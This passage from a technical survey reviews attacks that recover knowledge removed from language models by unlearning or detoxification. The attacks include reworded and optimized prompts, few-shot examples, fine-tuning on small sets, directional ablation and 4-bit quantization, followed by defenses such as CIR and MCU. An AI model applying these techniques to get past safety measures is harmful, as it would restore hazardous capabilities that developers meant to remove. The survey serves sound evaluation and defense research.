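| Examples | Solved questions or sample exchanges come first | The ability survived, unless the examples contain the answer |
| Optimized text | A search algorithm picks text for its effect on the model | The ability survived, unless the text contains the answer |
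| Reintroduction | The prompt states the removed knowledge | The model can still use the knowledge, whether or not it kept any |

Prefilled answers are a separate attack, because they require control over the start of the model's reply.

### Reworded questions and examples

The early evidence comes from unlearned models, where new prompts might bring back the removed knowledge. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested versions of Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B unlearned with RMU or with LLMU, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely. They reworded or translated multiple-choice questions, or put five solved questions in front. The largest reported accuracy gain, 1,750%, took a Llama model from 1.0% to 17.8% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, still below the 25% expected from guessing. No prompt raised any unlearned model above 40%, whereas the original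 models had scored between 42% and 71%.

Scores can fall below chance because a reply that picks no option counts as wrong. Dividing overall accuracy by accuracy on answered questions gives the share of questions the model answered. For that Llama model, translation raised the share from about 2% (1.0 / 51.4) to 38% (17.8 / 46.8). Its accuracy on answered questions stayed close to the original model's 46.6%. This suggests that LLMU left much of the knowledge in place, though the 51.4% comes from few answers. With RMU, the best rewording raised the share answered from 18% to 60%, but accuracy on those questions fell from 33.6% to 27.4%, barely better than guessing.

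In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) dealt with the format problem by also recording which option letter the model rated most likely. They tested eight methods and found that rewording made little difference to RMU, circuit breakers or PB&J, a method that learns projections chosen to damage performance on hazardous text while barely changing other outputs. The exception was ELM, which trains a model to respond as a non-expert would. Adding irrelevant filler text in another language raised an ELM-trained Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP biology from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% before unlearning. The filler also made the correct answers readable from the residual stream, so the knowledge was still in the weights.

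In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) put solved questions before the test question. With most methods, accuracy stayed near 25% or fell toward it. ELM was again the exception. With ELM on Zephyr, examples from ordinary high school and college biology raised accuracy from 26.6% to 55.8%, while examples from the hazardous test itself raised it only to 39.7%. The examples apparently didn't work by supplying relevant knowledge, since the less relevant ones helped more.

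*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that stressing a question's key words recovered about twice as much supposedly unlearned knowledge as sampling answers at random. But identifying those words requires the model from before unlearning.

### Optimized text

An unlearned model that scores low on direct questions can still score much higher under optimized prompts. Diamant and colleagues compared several unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, which scored 69.1% on WMDP biology before unlearning. A version unlearned with OrthoGrad, which adjusts its updates to avoid interfering with retained data, scored 27.4% on direct questions and 62.5% under an enhanced version of GCG. The SimNPO version went from 26.1% to 60.1%. Two attacks that didn't use the model's weights left both versions at about 25%.

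RMU stayed at 28.1% under the optimized prompts, but the RMU model also scored only 26% on harmless questions close to the hazardous topics, compared with 100% for the original model. Its resistance may therefore be partly due to general damage to the model.

Access to the weights doesn't always produce the strongest prompt. Against ELM on Zephyr, a multi-turn attack that used only the model's replies reached 54.1%, compared with 49.3% for GCG, which uses the weights.

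Diamant and colleagues discarded another automated attack because its prompts sometimes contained the answer or hints toward it. A search for prompts that produce correct answers can succeed by including the answers in the prompts, and the score then measures reading comprehension.

### Putting the knowledge back in context

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect unlearning can't stop a model from using knowledge that the prompt supplies. Let M be the original model, U the unlearned one, x a question about the removed subject and c some added context. They define "ununlearning" as reintroducing the knowledge through c so that

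U(c + x) ≈ M(x)

Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a model that represents a tiger as a big, striped cat and a zebra as a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer can remove the concept of a tiger, but removing "big" and "striped" would damage the concept of a zebra. A user can then define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again. A model never trained on tigers would have the same weakness, so no improvement in unlearning would fix it. The researchers conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and replies.

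The paper contains no experiments. Its argument is strongest when only a short definition is missing. A user who has to supply a long technical procedure already has most of what the model could have provided. A search tool weakens this objection because it can find the procedure for the user.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models lacked the filtered knowledge but could still use it when it appeared in context. Circuit breakers helped, but none of the defenses tested withstood fine-tuning combined with retrieval of the missing information.

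Putting the removed material back in the prompt may still work less well on an unlearned model than on one that never learned it. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) finds that existing unlearning methods can impair a model's use of forgotten knowledge even when the prompt states it. This side effect hinders users who have a legitimate document to discuss, but it also partially protects against misuse.

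### Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning

A harmless example in the prompt can undo part of a safeguard without supplying any hazardous knowledge. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tested this on a method that uses projection to protect harmless abilities during unlearning. The method first collects the main directions of a matrix's inputs on harmless technical questions, as the columns of V. It then restricts the weight change ΔW:

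W' = W + ΔW(I - V V^T)

If an input h lies entirely within the protected directions, then (I - V V^T)h = 0, so W'h = Wh and the edit has no effect on it. Unlike the weight projection described earlier, which removes a direction from a matrix's output, this projection acts on the input and keeps the edit away from the protected directions.

Ronchetti made the edit in two ways. The trained version learns ΔW with LoRA, by making hazardous text less likely. The closed-form version needs no training and subtracts the main hazardous input directions, except where they overlap with the protected ones. Ronchetti then gave Qwen3.5-4B 519 hazardous requests, with between zero and four harmless question-and-answer pairs in front. These are the attack success rates:

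| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | No example | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.92% | 37.38% | 19.27% | 15.99% |
| Trained edit | 1.54% | 15.80% | 12.14% | 10.40% |
| Closed-form edit | 18.69% | 30.06% | 15.80% | 12.14% |
| LoRA without the protection | 4.24% | 0.00% | 0.58% | 0.19% |

The trained edit cut attack success by 91.4% without an example and by 57.7% with one. Adding a single example raised the number of successful requests against the edited model from 8 to 82. The example also made the unedited model much more compliant, so the absolute reduction from the edit still grew, from 16.4 to 21.6 percentage points.

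LoRA without the protection best resisted attacks that use examples. Ronchetti attributes this to the unrestricted edit disrupting the model's processing of the harmless examples themselves. If so, preserving a model's ability to learn from context also leaves it open to these attacks.

The edit mainly changed the model's willingness to comply. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. SmolLM3-3B, which almost never refused before the edit, hardly changed under either version of it. This suggests that the method strengthens refusals a model already has. On Gemma-3-4B, the trained edit lowered compliance with direct hazardous requests only from 30.6% to 23.3%.

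Ronchetti also fine-tuned the edited Qwen model on hazardous text for 100 steps and saw no recovery in WMDP accuracy. But the edit had lowered that accuracy by little more than a percentage point, so there was almost nothing to recover. The experiments didn't include optimized prompts.

### Three attacks on the same detoxified models

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, February 2026) introduced REPO, which trains a model until its activations no longer distinguish toxic text from harmless text. The study allows a direct comparison of fine-tuning, activation changes and prompts on the same behavior, toxicity.

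The training data pair each prompt with one toxic and one nontoxic continuation. A small classifier reads the last layer's activation at every token and learns to tell which kind of continuation it came from, while the language model learns to make the classifier fail. The language model minimizes

α × (change in predictions on nontoxic text) - (1 - α) × (classifier's error)

where α sets the balance between preserving ordinary behavior and erasing toxicity. Next-token scores are a linear function of the last activation. If both continuations lead to the same activation, the model must therefore predict the same next token after either.

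Training GPT-2 Small against a linear classifier lowered its toxicity from 0.512 to 0.240, and training it against a two-layer classifier lowered it to 0.191. This is weak evidence that projection, which removes only linear components, may miss some of what a model uses to produce toxic text.

Sepahvand and colleagues compared REPO with DPO, RMU, circuit breakers and NPO, which trains a model to make the toxic continuations less likely. They attacked every model in three ways:

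- **Relearning:** they fine-tuned it on 10 toxic examples.
- **Directional ablation:** at each layer, they found the average difference between the original and detoxified models' activations on toxic text, and removed that component while the detoxified model ran.
- **Optimized prompts:** an enhanced GCG searched for a prefix that made the detoxified model's activations resemble the original's.

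The scores below are average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, as rated by the Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector. Before detoxification, GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513 and Gemma 2B scored 0.486.

| Model and method | Before attack | Relearning | Directional ablation | Optimized prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.308 | 0.208 |
| GPT-2 Medium, NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.335 | 0.347 |
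| GPT-2 Medium, DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.315 | 0.660 |
| GPT-2 Medium, RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.525 | 0.389 |
| GPT-2 Medium, circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.335 | 0.393 |
| Gemma 2B, REPO | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| Gemma 2B, NPO | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.442 | 0.472 |
| Gemma 2B, DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.248 | 0.269 |
| Gemma 2B, RMU | 0.356 | 0.579 | 0.357 | 0.358 |
| Gemma 2B, circuit breakers | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.415 | 0.428 |

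REPO had the lowest toxicity after every attack, but testing it only with prompts would have overstated its robustness. On GPT-2 Medium, it had removed 0.307 of the original toxicity. Optimized prompts brought back 0.002 of that, or less than 1%, while relearning brought back 29% and directional ablation 33%.

No attack was strongest in every case. Optimized prompts more than undid DPO on GPT-2 Medium, and relearning did the same to circuit breakers. On Gemma 2B, NPO and circuit breakers had removed so little toxicity that we can infer little about their robustness from their small changes under attack. RMU's scores may also be misleading because, on GPT-2 Small, the edited model responded to toxic prompts with mostly unintelligible text, which a detector can score as harmless.

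Fine-tuning on nontoxic text hardly affected REPO (0.207 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.216 on Gemma 2B), so the attack depended on the toxic examples. It used only ten of them, which is still a very light attack. The other two attacks require the original model, and anyone who has that already has a toxic model. These attacks are therefore more useful for measuring what detoxification left behind than as realistic threats.

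None of the five methods is a one-time weight projection. The relearning results probably apply best to ProFS and GLOSS, since both also leave a network that can be trained further. The ablation results apply least, because projection adds no offset for that attack to remove.

### What a prompt-only test can support

One successful prompt proves that a behavior survived the edit, provided the prompt didn't supply the behavior itself. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the behavior is gone, because nobody can try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the worst behavior found in such a test is only a lower bound on the worst the model could produce.

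One study compared five prompt attacks with six kinds of tampering (changes to the weights or activations) on Llama-3-8B models unlearned with eight methods. PB&J, the method based on projections, lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 70% to 31%. The best prompt attack raised it only to 32%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 64%. For a model with public weights, passing a prompt test is therefore almost no evidence that the knowledge is gone.

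If the weights stay private, prompt tests cover the kind of attack users can make, but only the prompts somebody thought to try. Che and colleagues suggest using fine-tuning as a stress test for untried prompts. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models, and at least as much as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might recover, but not a guaranteed upper limit. On the DPO-trained GPT-2 Medium, optimized prompts raised toxicity to 0.660, while relearning raised it only to 0.357.

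## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

Fine-tuning usually recovers more unlearned knowledge than prompting does, but the knowledge may still have been in the weights, or the model may have relearned it from the fine-tuning data. Since 2024, researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by fine-tuning on data that doesn't contain the answers, or by changing the weights without using any data. Their results suggest that most unlearning methods leave much of the knowledge in the weights and make it harder to access.

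### How RMU and NPO work

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) dates from the same project as the WMDP test, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its training loss at one chosen layer as

loss = |h_new(forget) - c u|^2 + α |h_new(retain) - h_old(retain)|^2

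Here h_old and h_new are the activations before and during training, u is a fixed random vector, c sets the length of the target, and α weights the second term. Suppose c u is (6, 8). A hazardous token with activation (1, 1) adds 5^2 + 7^2 = 74 to the loss, so training pushes its activation toward (6, 8). A harmless token whose activation started at (1, 1) adds nothing as long as it stays there.

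Later layers then receive nearly the same vector for any hazardous text. Dang and colleagues show that this makes the model less confident about its next token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. But RMU trains only some of the lower layers, so any facts stored in the other layers' weights are unchanged.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) acts on the model's answers instead. It is a modification of gradient ascent, which pushes against an unwanted answer just as hard after the answer has become very unlikely, and so can quickly reduce a model to gibberish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a loss whose push fades. If r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, and β is a positive constant, then

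loss = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

The strength of the push is the slope of this loss with respect to the answer's log probability:

2 r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β = 1, the slope starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. Under gradient ascent, the slope would stay at 1.

RMU's loss depends on activations at one layer and NPO's depends on output probabilities, so neither measures whether a fact is still stored. Training can lower either loss by preventing the model from retrieving a fact that remains in its weights.

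### Attacks on RMU, NPO and refusal training

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, asked whether unlearning protects hazardous knowledge better than ordinary safety training does. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model: the public RMU version, one they trained with NPO plus a loss to preserve other abilities, and one they trained with DPO to refuse questions about the hazardous subjects. They counted the option to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so it couldn't score badly just by refusing.

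The unprotected model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. The protected versions scored as follows:

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Ablating one direction per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Optimized prompts | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
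| Pruning 0.9–2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |

RMU lost more of its effect than refusal training did under every attack except the last. With ten retain-set examples, the RMU version recovered 92% of the accuracy it had lost ((61.6 - 29.9) / (64.4 - 29.9)), compared with 80% for refusal training and 66% for NPO. With 1,000, all three versions recovered fully.

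The ablation removed the average difference between the original and protected models' activations at each layer, as in the toxicity tests by Sepahvand and colleagues. If RMU's training had reached its target exactly, every hazardous token's activation would have been the scaled random vector c u, and removing that direction would have left no information for answering the questions. Since accuracy returned to its original level, the normal activations must still have been present alongside a much larger random vector.

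The optimized prompts were prefixes tuned on only six questions, but they worked across the test. The prefixes that recovered the most accuracy didn't always make the RMU model write coherently. Others restored fluent conversation, but the answers were often wrong.

NPO held up best in most of the tests, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs that it unlearned more deeply. But it lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%. Refusal training lowered it more than either, to 49.7%.

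The ten retain-set examples are the best evidence of hiding. They came from general biology and are too few to contain the answers to the test's 1,273 questions, so most of the recovered answers must have come from the weights. For the NPO and DPO models, the examples were also multiple-choice questions in the same format as the test, so they may mainly have taught those models to answer such questions again.

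One weakness is that a model that regains general biology can also guess better about hazardous biology. This is plausible because RMU can also damage harmless knowledge close to the hazardous topics, as Diamant and colleagues found. Łucki and colleagues didn't compare against a model that had never learned the hazardous material, so they couldn't measure how much such guessing contributed.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

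Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that largely rules out both guessing and new learning. They count a fact as removed only if the unlearned weights give no information about it. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, and the model had learned that instead, complete unlearning should leave weights that nobody could tell apart from the real ones. In symbols,

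I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning method and I the mutual information, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about the other.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it in four steps:

1. They collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another. Knowing that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980 doesn't reveal when Juan Carlos became king of Spain.
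2. They unlearn all of these facts.
3. They split the facts at random into two sets, T and V, and fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. They test it on V.

Training on T can undo a general tendency to withhold the facts, but it can't teach the facts in V, so if accuracy on V rises, the information must have been in the weights.

Deeb and Roger checked the test using random birth years for invented people. A model that had never seen the birth years scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. To create a model that was certain to be hiding its knowledge, they taught it the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, so the weights that had learned the facts did not change during unlearning. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35%, and retraining on T quickly raised it to 83%.

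The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and facts from its original training: dates of 20th-century events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions taken out. T had 628 facts and V had 157. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts with RMU, with gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained text, or by training on wrong answers. They measured

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after training on T)

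The rate was at least 88% for every method among versions that kept at least 95% of the original model's accuracy on retained knowledge. Dividing by the retrained original model's accuracy accounts for any benefit from practice with the question format.

The 88% is higher than the share of lost accuracy that came back, because guessing alone gives a recovery rate well above zero. Suppose the original model scores 70% on V after retraining. An unlearned model with a recovery rate of 88% then scores 61.6%, while one that only guesses scores 25% and has a recovery rate of 25 / 70 = 36%. Measured from the guessing level, the first model has recovered (61.6 - 25) / (70 - 25) = 81%.

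Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, retraining on T still brought back most of the event dates.

Results differed for the invented birth years, which the model had learned in a separate fine-tuning run. The recovery rate stayed high with RMU but was below 35%, close to chance, with the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which makes them easier to remove. They tested only one such dataset, but if the pattern holds, tests that first teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does, may overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes knowledge from the original training.

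A low score on V doesn't prove removal either, since a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, and training on T would then not expose the rest. The test also needs separate facts, so it can't measure whether a model has lost a skill such as coding. It likewise can't show whether a detoxified model has lost its toxicity, because training on almost any toxic examples would teach the model to be toxic in general.

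### Benign relearning

Even public background material can bring back unlearned answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, call this benign relearning. They unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on general paragraphs based on public articles, after checking that none of the paragraphs directly answered a test question. Another language model rated the written answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10:

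| Unlearning method (trained with LoRA) | After unlearning | After benign relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained text | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The original model scored 5.92. These ratings may overstate how much knowledge returned, because unlearned models often write nonsense and any fine-tuning that restores readable text could raise the score.

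Testing for a specific missing name avoids this problem. The team made a Llama-2 model forget Harry Potter, then fine-tuned it on excerpts from which they had removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked about the character who campaigns for house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before this fine-tuning and "Hermione Granger" afterwards. The attack recovered the missing name more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but it worked less well after longer unlearning.

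Hu and colleagues attribute the effect to associations that unlearning leaves behind. They trained a model to memorize lists of names that included "Anthony Mark", unlearned the lists, and then fine-tuned the model on fragments ending in "Anthony". After the longest fine-tuning run, the model produced the full pair 100% of the time when the pair had appeared seven times in each list, 23% when it had appeared three times, and never when it had appeared once.

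The researchers could easily restore an RMU model's multiple-choice answers, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences correctly. Their attack worked much better when they knew which layer RMU had targeted.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that the form of the fine-tuning text matters more than its topic. One of Hu and colleagues' comparisons fits this. Lists of English female names, which resemble the forgotten lists but don't include "Anthony", restored the pair 20% of the time, while Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it only 9%, no better than gibberish. If form matters this much, developers can't protect a model just by screening fine-tuning data for hazardous subjects.

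### Recovery through quantization

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. It uses no text about the forgotten subject, so it can't teach the model anything new. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that quantizing an unlearned model can still bring back most of the forgotten material (*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*).

The simplest form rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

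Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N-1)

where N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight is 200 and unlearning changes another weight from 30 to 34. With 4 bits, the step is 25 and both values round to 25, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, the step is about 1.56 and the values round to about 29.7 and 34.4, so the change survives. Unlearning methods usually make small changes to the weights, to avoid damaging other abilities. Zhang and colleagues argue that 4-bit rounding therefore gives the unlearned model nearly the same weights as a quantized copy of the original.

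One study tested whether quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, brings back unlearned material. It used models that had memorized BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. With unlearning methods that also protect other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the material they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Results at 8 bits were close to those at full precision. 4-bit methods that use general text to adjust the rounding gave nearly the same results as simple rounding.

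The percentage of knowledge recovered depends on which version of the original model is the baseline. In one case, a measure of word-for-word recall of the books was 99.8 before unlearning, 13.0 after it and 75.6 after quantization. Zhang and colleagues report this as a rise from 13% to about 89%. The 89% matches a comparison with the quantized original, which scored 85.3. Compared with the original at full precision, the model recovered to 76%.

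Models trained with plain gradient ascent, which does nothing to protect other abilities, showed no measurable recall of the unlearned material even after quantization, but they also scored zero on the material they were supposed to keep. Zhang and colleagues propose making larger changes to fewer parts of the model. This largely prevented the unlearned material from being recovered, though in one case it lowered the model's score on a test of factual knowledge from 6.7 to 0.

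The experiments didn't include weight projection. A projection changes the entry in row i and column j of a matrix by d_i r_j, which may be small compared with a 4-bit step, so rounding could restore some of the matrix's output along d. Anyone who quantizes an edited model can check this by recalculating d^T W for the quantized matrix.

### Newer models and methods

RMU has fared little better on a newer model. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied Deeb and Roger's test to Llama-3.1-8B:

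| Subject | Before unlearning | After RMU | After retraining on other forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |

Retraining recovered 90% of the lost accuracy in cybersecurity and 62% in biology. The lower figure for biology may partly reflect general damage, since RMU had lowered the biology model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%. After unlearning with MLP Breaking, a more recent method that preserved MMLU much better, retraining raised cybersecurity accuracy from 27.3% back to 55.8%.

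Xiao and colleagues trace the weakness to the directions in which unlearning changes the activations. A few directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations, and unlearning mostly acts along those. Their simplified theory predicts that the share of the change reversed along a direction is

1 - exp(-a σ^2 t)

where σ^2 is the variance of the activations along the direction, t is the number of retraining steps and a is a constant. When retraining has reversed 95% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The measurements showed the same pattern, with recovery often above 90% along the leading directions. Some methods built to survive fine-tuning therefore aim at the low-variance directions instead.

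Other recent tests also found that models recovered forgotten knowledge, but these tests fine-tuned the models directly on the forgotten material. In *BLADE* (2026), the unlearning from two newer methods, BLADE and PDU, weakened after one pass of fine-tuning on TOFU's forget set. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO quickly recovered the forgotten facts. The paper's method, DareU, resisted recovery better, but not as well as a model retrained without the facts.

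Peleg and colleagues attacked unlearned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with optimized prompts. After DPO-based unlearning, the attack's success rate was 0.4 for Harry Potter, 0.8 for Star Wars and 0 for Shakespeare. After gradient ascent, the rate was 0 for all three, though those models may have been too damaged to answer.

### What fast relearning can prove

Fast recovery under fine-tuning does not by itself prove that the knowledge was intact. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that many tests add information to the model, making it hard to separate what the model already knew from what it learned during the test. This objection applies most directly to attacks that fine-tune on the forget set. It applies much less to Deeb and Roger's test, which keeps the tested facts out of the training data, and not at all to quantization.

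Recovery speed also means little without a baseline. Deeb and Roger point out that the number of training steps a model needs to recover doesn't show whether unlearning hid the information or removed it. A model that knows a lot of biology may learn a new biological fact quickly because it already has the background. Slow recovery can also mislead, because some defenses slow down fine-tuning without removing anything.

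A model retrained from scratch without the forgotten data is a suitable baseline. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) trained both unlearned and retrained models on the same five forgotten examples. Models unlearned with two methods, SSD and POUR-D, reached 90% accuracy on the forgotten material sooner than the retrained models did, which suggests they had kept some knowledge of it. Models unlearned with a third method, Amnesiac, did not recover within the training allowed.

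*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) used a similar control for facts that a model had lost through further training on other material, not through deliberate unlearning. In all three runs, the model relearned these facts faster than it learned matched facts it had never been taught. It showed no such advantage for facts where it had previously learned a wrong answer, so practice with the same kind of question didn't explain the difference.

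Even a clear advantage over a baseline in relearning speed shows only that some trace of the knowledge remained. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, places weakened knowledge between suppressed output and true forgetting. A model in that middle state could relearn a fact quickly even if no prompt or ablation could have made it produce the fact beforehand.

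## Removal methods built to survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on some of the facts it was meant to forget usually brings back others too, partly because the same strong directions in its activations carry both. Three recent methods therefore confine the unlearning update to weaker directions. Other researchers have inserted a fixed projection into the model or left the hazardous material out of its training data.

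### Why unlearning one fact affects others

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, start from the update that one token makes to a weight matrix, -s g a^T, where a is the matrix's input, g the gradient at its output and s the step size. This update changes the output for any other input b by

-s g (a^T b)

The effect on b is therefore proportional to the dot product a^T b, so unlearning one fact also disturbs every fact with a similar input.

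Inputs for different facts can be very similar. In a small Llama model, the update for unlearning that Paris is the capital of France had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for unlearning that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Its similarity with the update for the same Paris fact was only 0.54 when the fact was written in German and 0.16 when it was written in Russian. Much of the update evidently reflected the form of the sentence rather than the fact.

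Suppose the first coordinate of an input is common to all biology text and the second is specific to one hazardous fact. The hazardous fact has input a = (10, 1) and a harmless one has input b = (10, 0). Then a^T a = 101 and a^T b = 100, so unlearning the hazardous fact changes the harmless one 99% as much. Removing the shared coordinate from the update leaves a' = (0, 1), with a'^T a = 1 and a'^T b = 0. The step now has to be 101 times larger to have the same effect on the hazardous fact, but it doesn't change the harmless one.

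Sondej and Yang use the same overlap to explain relearning. If unlearning damages the shared coordinate, an attacker who trains the model on harmless biology repairs it, and the hazardous fact returns. If unlearning changes only the second coordinate, the model still recalls the harmless fact, so training on it repairs nothing.

### The CIR algorithm

CIR removes the shared part of each update as follows:

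1. It runs the model on short sentences that state the hazardous facts, and records a and g at every token for each MLP matrix it trains.
2. It finds the directions that are strong across these recordings. For the inputs, these are the mean and the top 24 principal components. For the gradients, they are the mean and the top 36.
3. On the next pass through the sentences, it subtracts the components along those directions, leaving a' and g'.
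4. It changes the matrix by -s g' a'^T, summed over the tokens. It can also train on harmless text between steps to limit side effects.
5. After each pass it recalculates the directions, because they drift as the weights change.
6. It stops when the loss on ordinary text has risen by 0.1%.

The unlearning loss, MLP Breaking, pushes the MLPs' outputs on hazardous text toward right angles with their original values.

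The strict stopping rule came from 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attack usually reversed the unlearning done after general performance began to drop, but not the unlearning done before that. This fits the idea that attackers repair shared damage, although later steps might be more fragile for other reasons that the runs don't rule out.

ProFS and GLOSS delete a subspace from the weights, whereas CIR deletes one from each update, so the strong directions remain in the model. ProFS and GLOSS also look for directions that many toxic texts share. If directions common to many texts are the easiest to restore, those two methods may remove the wrong ones. But they choose directions that distinguish toxic text from harmless text or match abusive words, and these need not be the strongest directions overall.

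### MCU and RepSelect

In May 2026, Xiao and colleagues introduced Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which changes the loss instead of the update. It removes the mean and the strongest principal components from the model's activations before calculating an unlearning loss such as RMU or MLP Breaking, so moving activations along those directions doesn't lower the loss. MCU can be combined with CIR.

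Their recovery formula implies that fine-tuning reverses changes along weak directions slowly, not that it never does. They therefore add a second argument, based on what the texts in a training batch have in common. Let ρ be the share of the variation along a direction that texts on the same topic share, and B the number of texts in a batch. The ratio of useful signal to noise in the attacker's gradient is roughly

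sqrt(B ρ / (1 - ρ))

With 16 texts, this is 12 when ρ = 0.9 and 0.4 when ρ = 0.01. Along a weak direction, the contributions of different facts mostly cancel, so training on some facts does little to recover the others. This protects facts that the attacker doesn't have, but doesn't stop an attacker from teaching the model a forgotten fact directly.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, followed in June with a method that takes a single step. It first trains a temporary LoRA on the harmful data so that the model shows the unwanted behavior openly. It then adds up the gradient for each MLP matrix over the whole forget set and applies SVD to the total. The method shrinks the 512 strongest directions instead of deleting them, by a factor

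λ_min / λ_i

where λ_i is the singular value of the direction and λ_min is the smallest of the 512. A direction 50 times as strong as the weakest keeps 2% of its component. After shrinking both the input and output sides in this way, RepSelect discards the LoRA and applies the result once.

The researchers also simulated an attacker fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Of the weight change within the strongest directions they analyzed, the top 50 directions accounted for 34% in the attacker's fine-tuning, 33–41% in other unlearning methods, and about 6% in RepSelect.

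### Accuracy after a fine-tuning attack

Xiao and colleagues tested CIR and MCU on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's method, which retrains the model on some forgotten facts and tests it on others:

| Method | Cybersecurity, before attack | After attack | Biology, before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
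| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% |

SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) trains a model so that small changes to its weights don't undo the unlearning.

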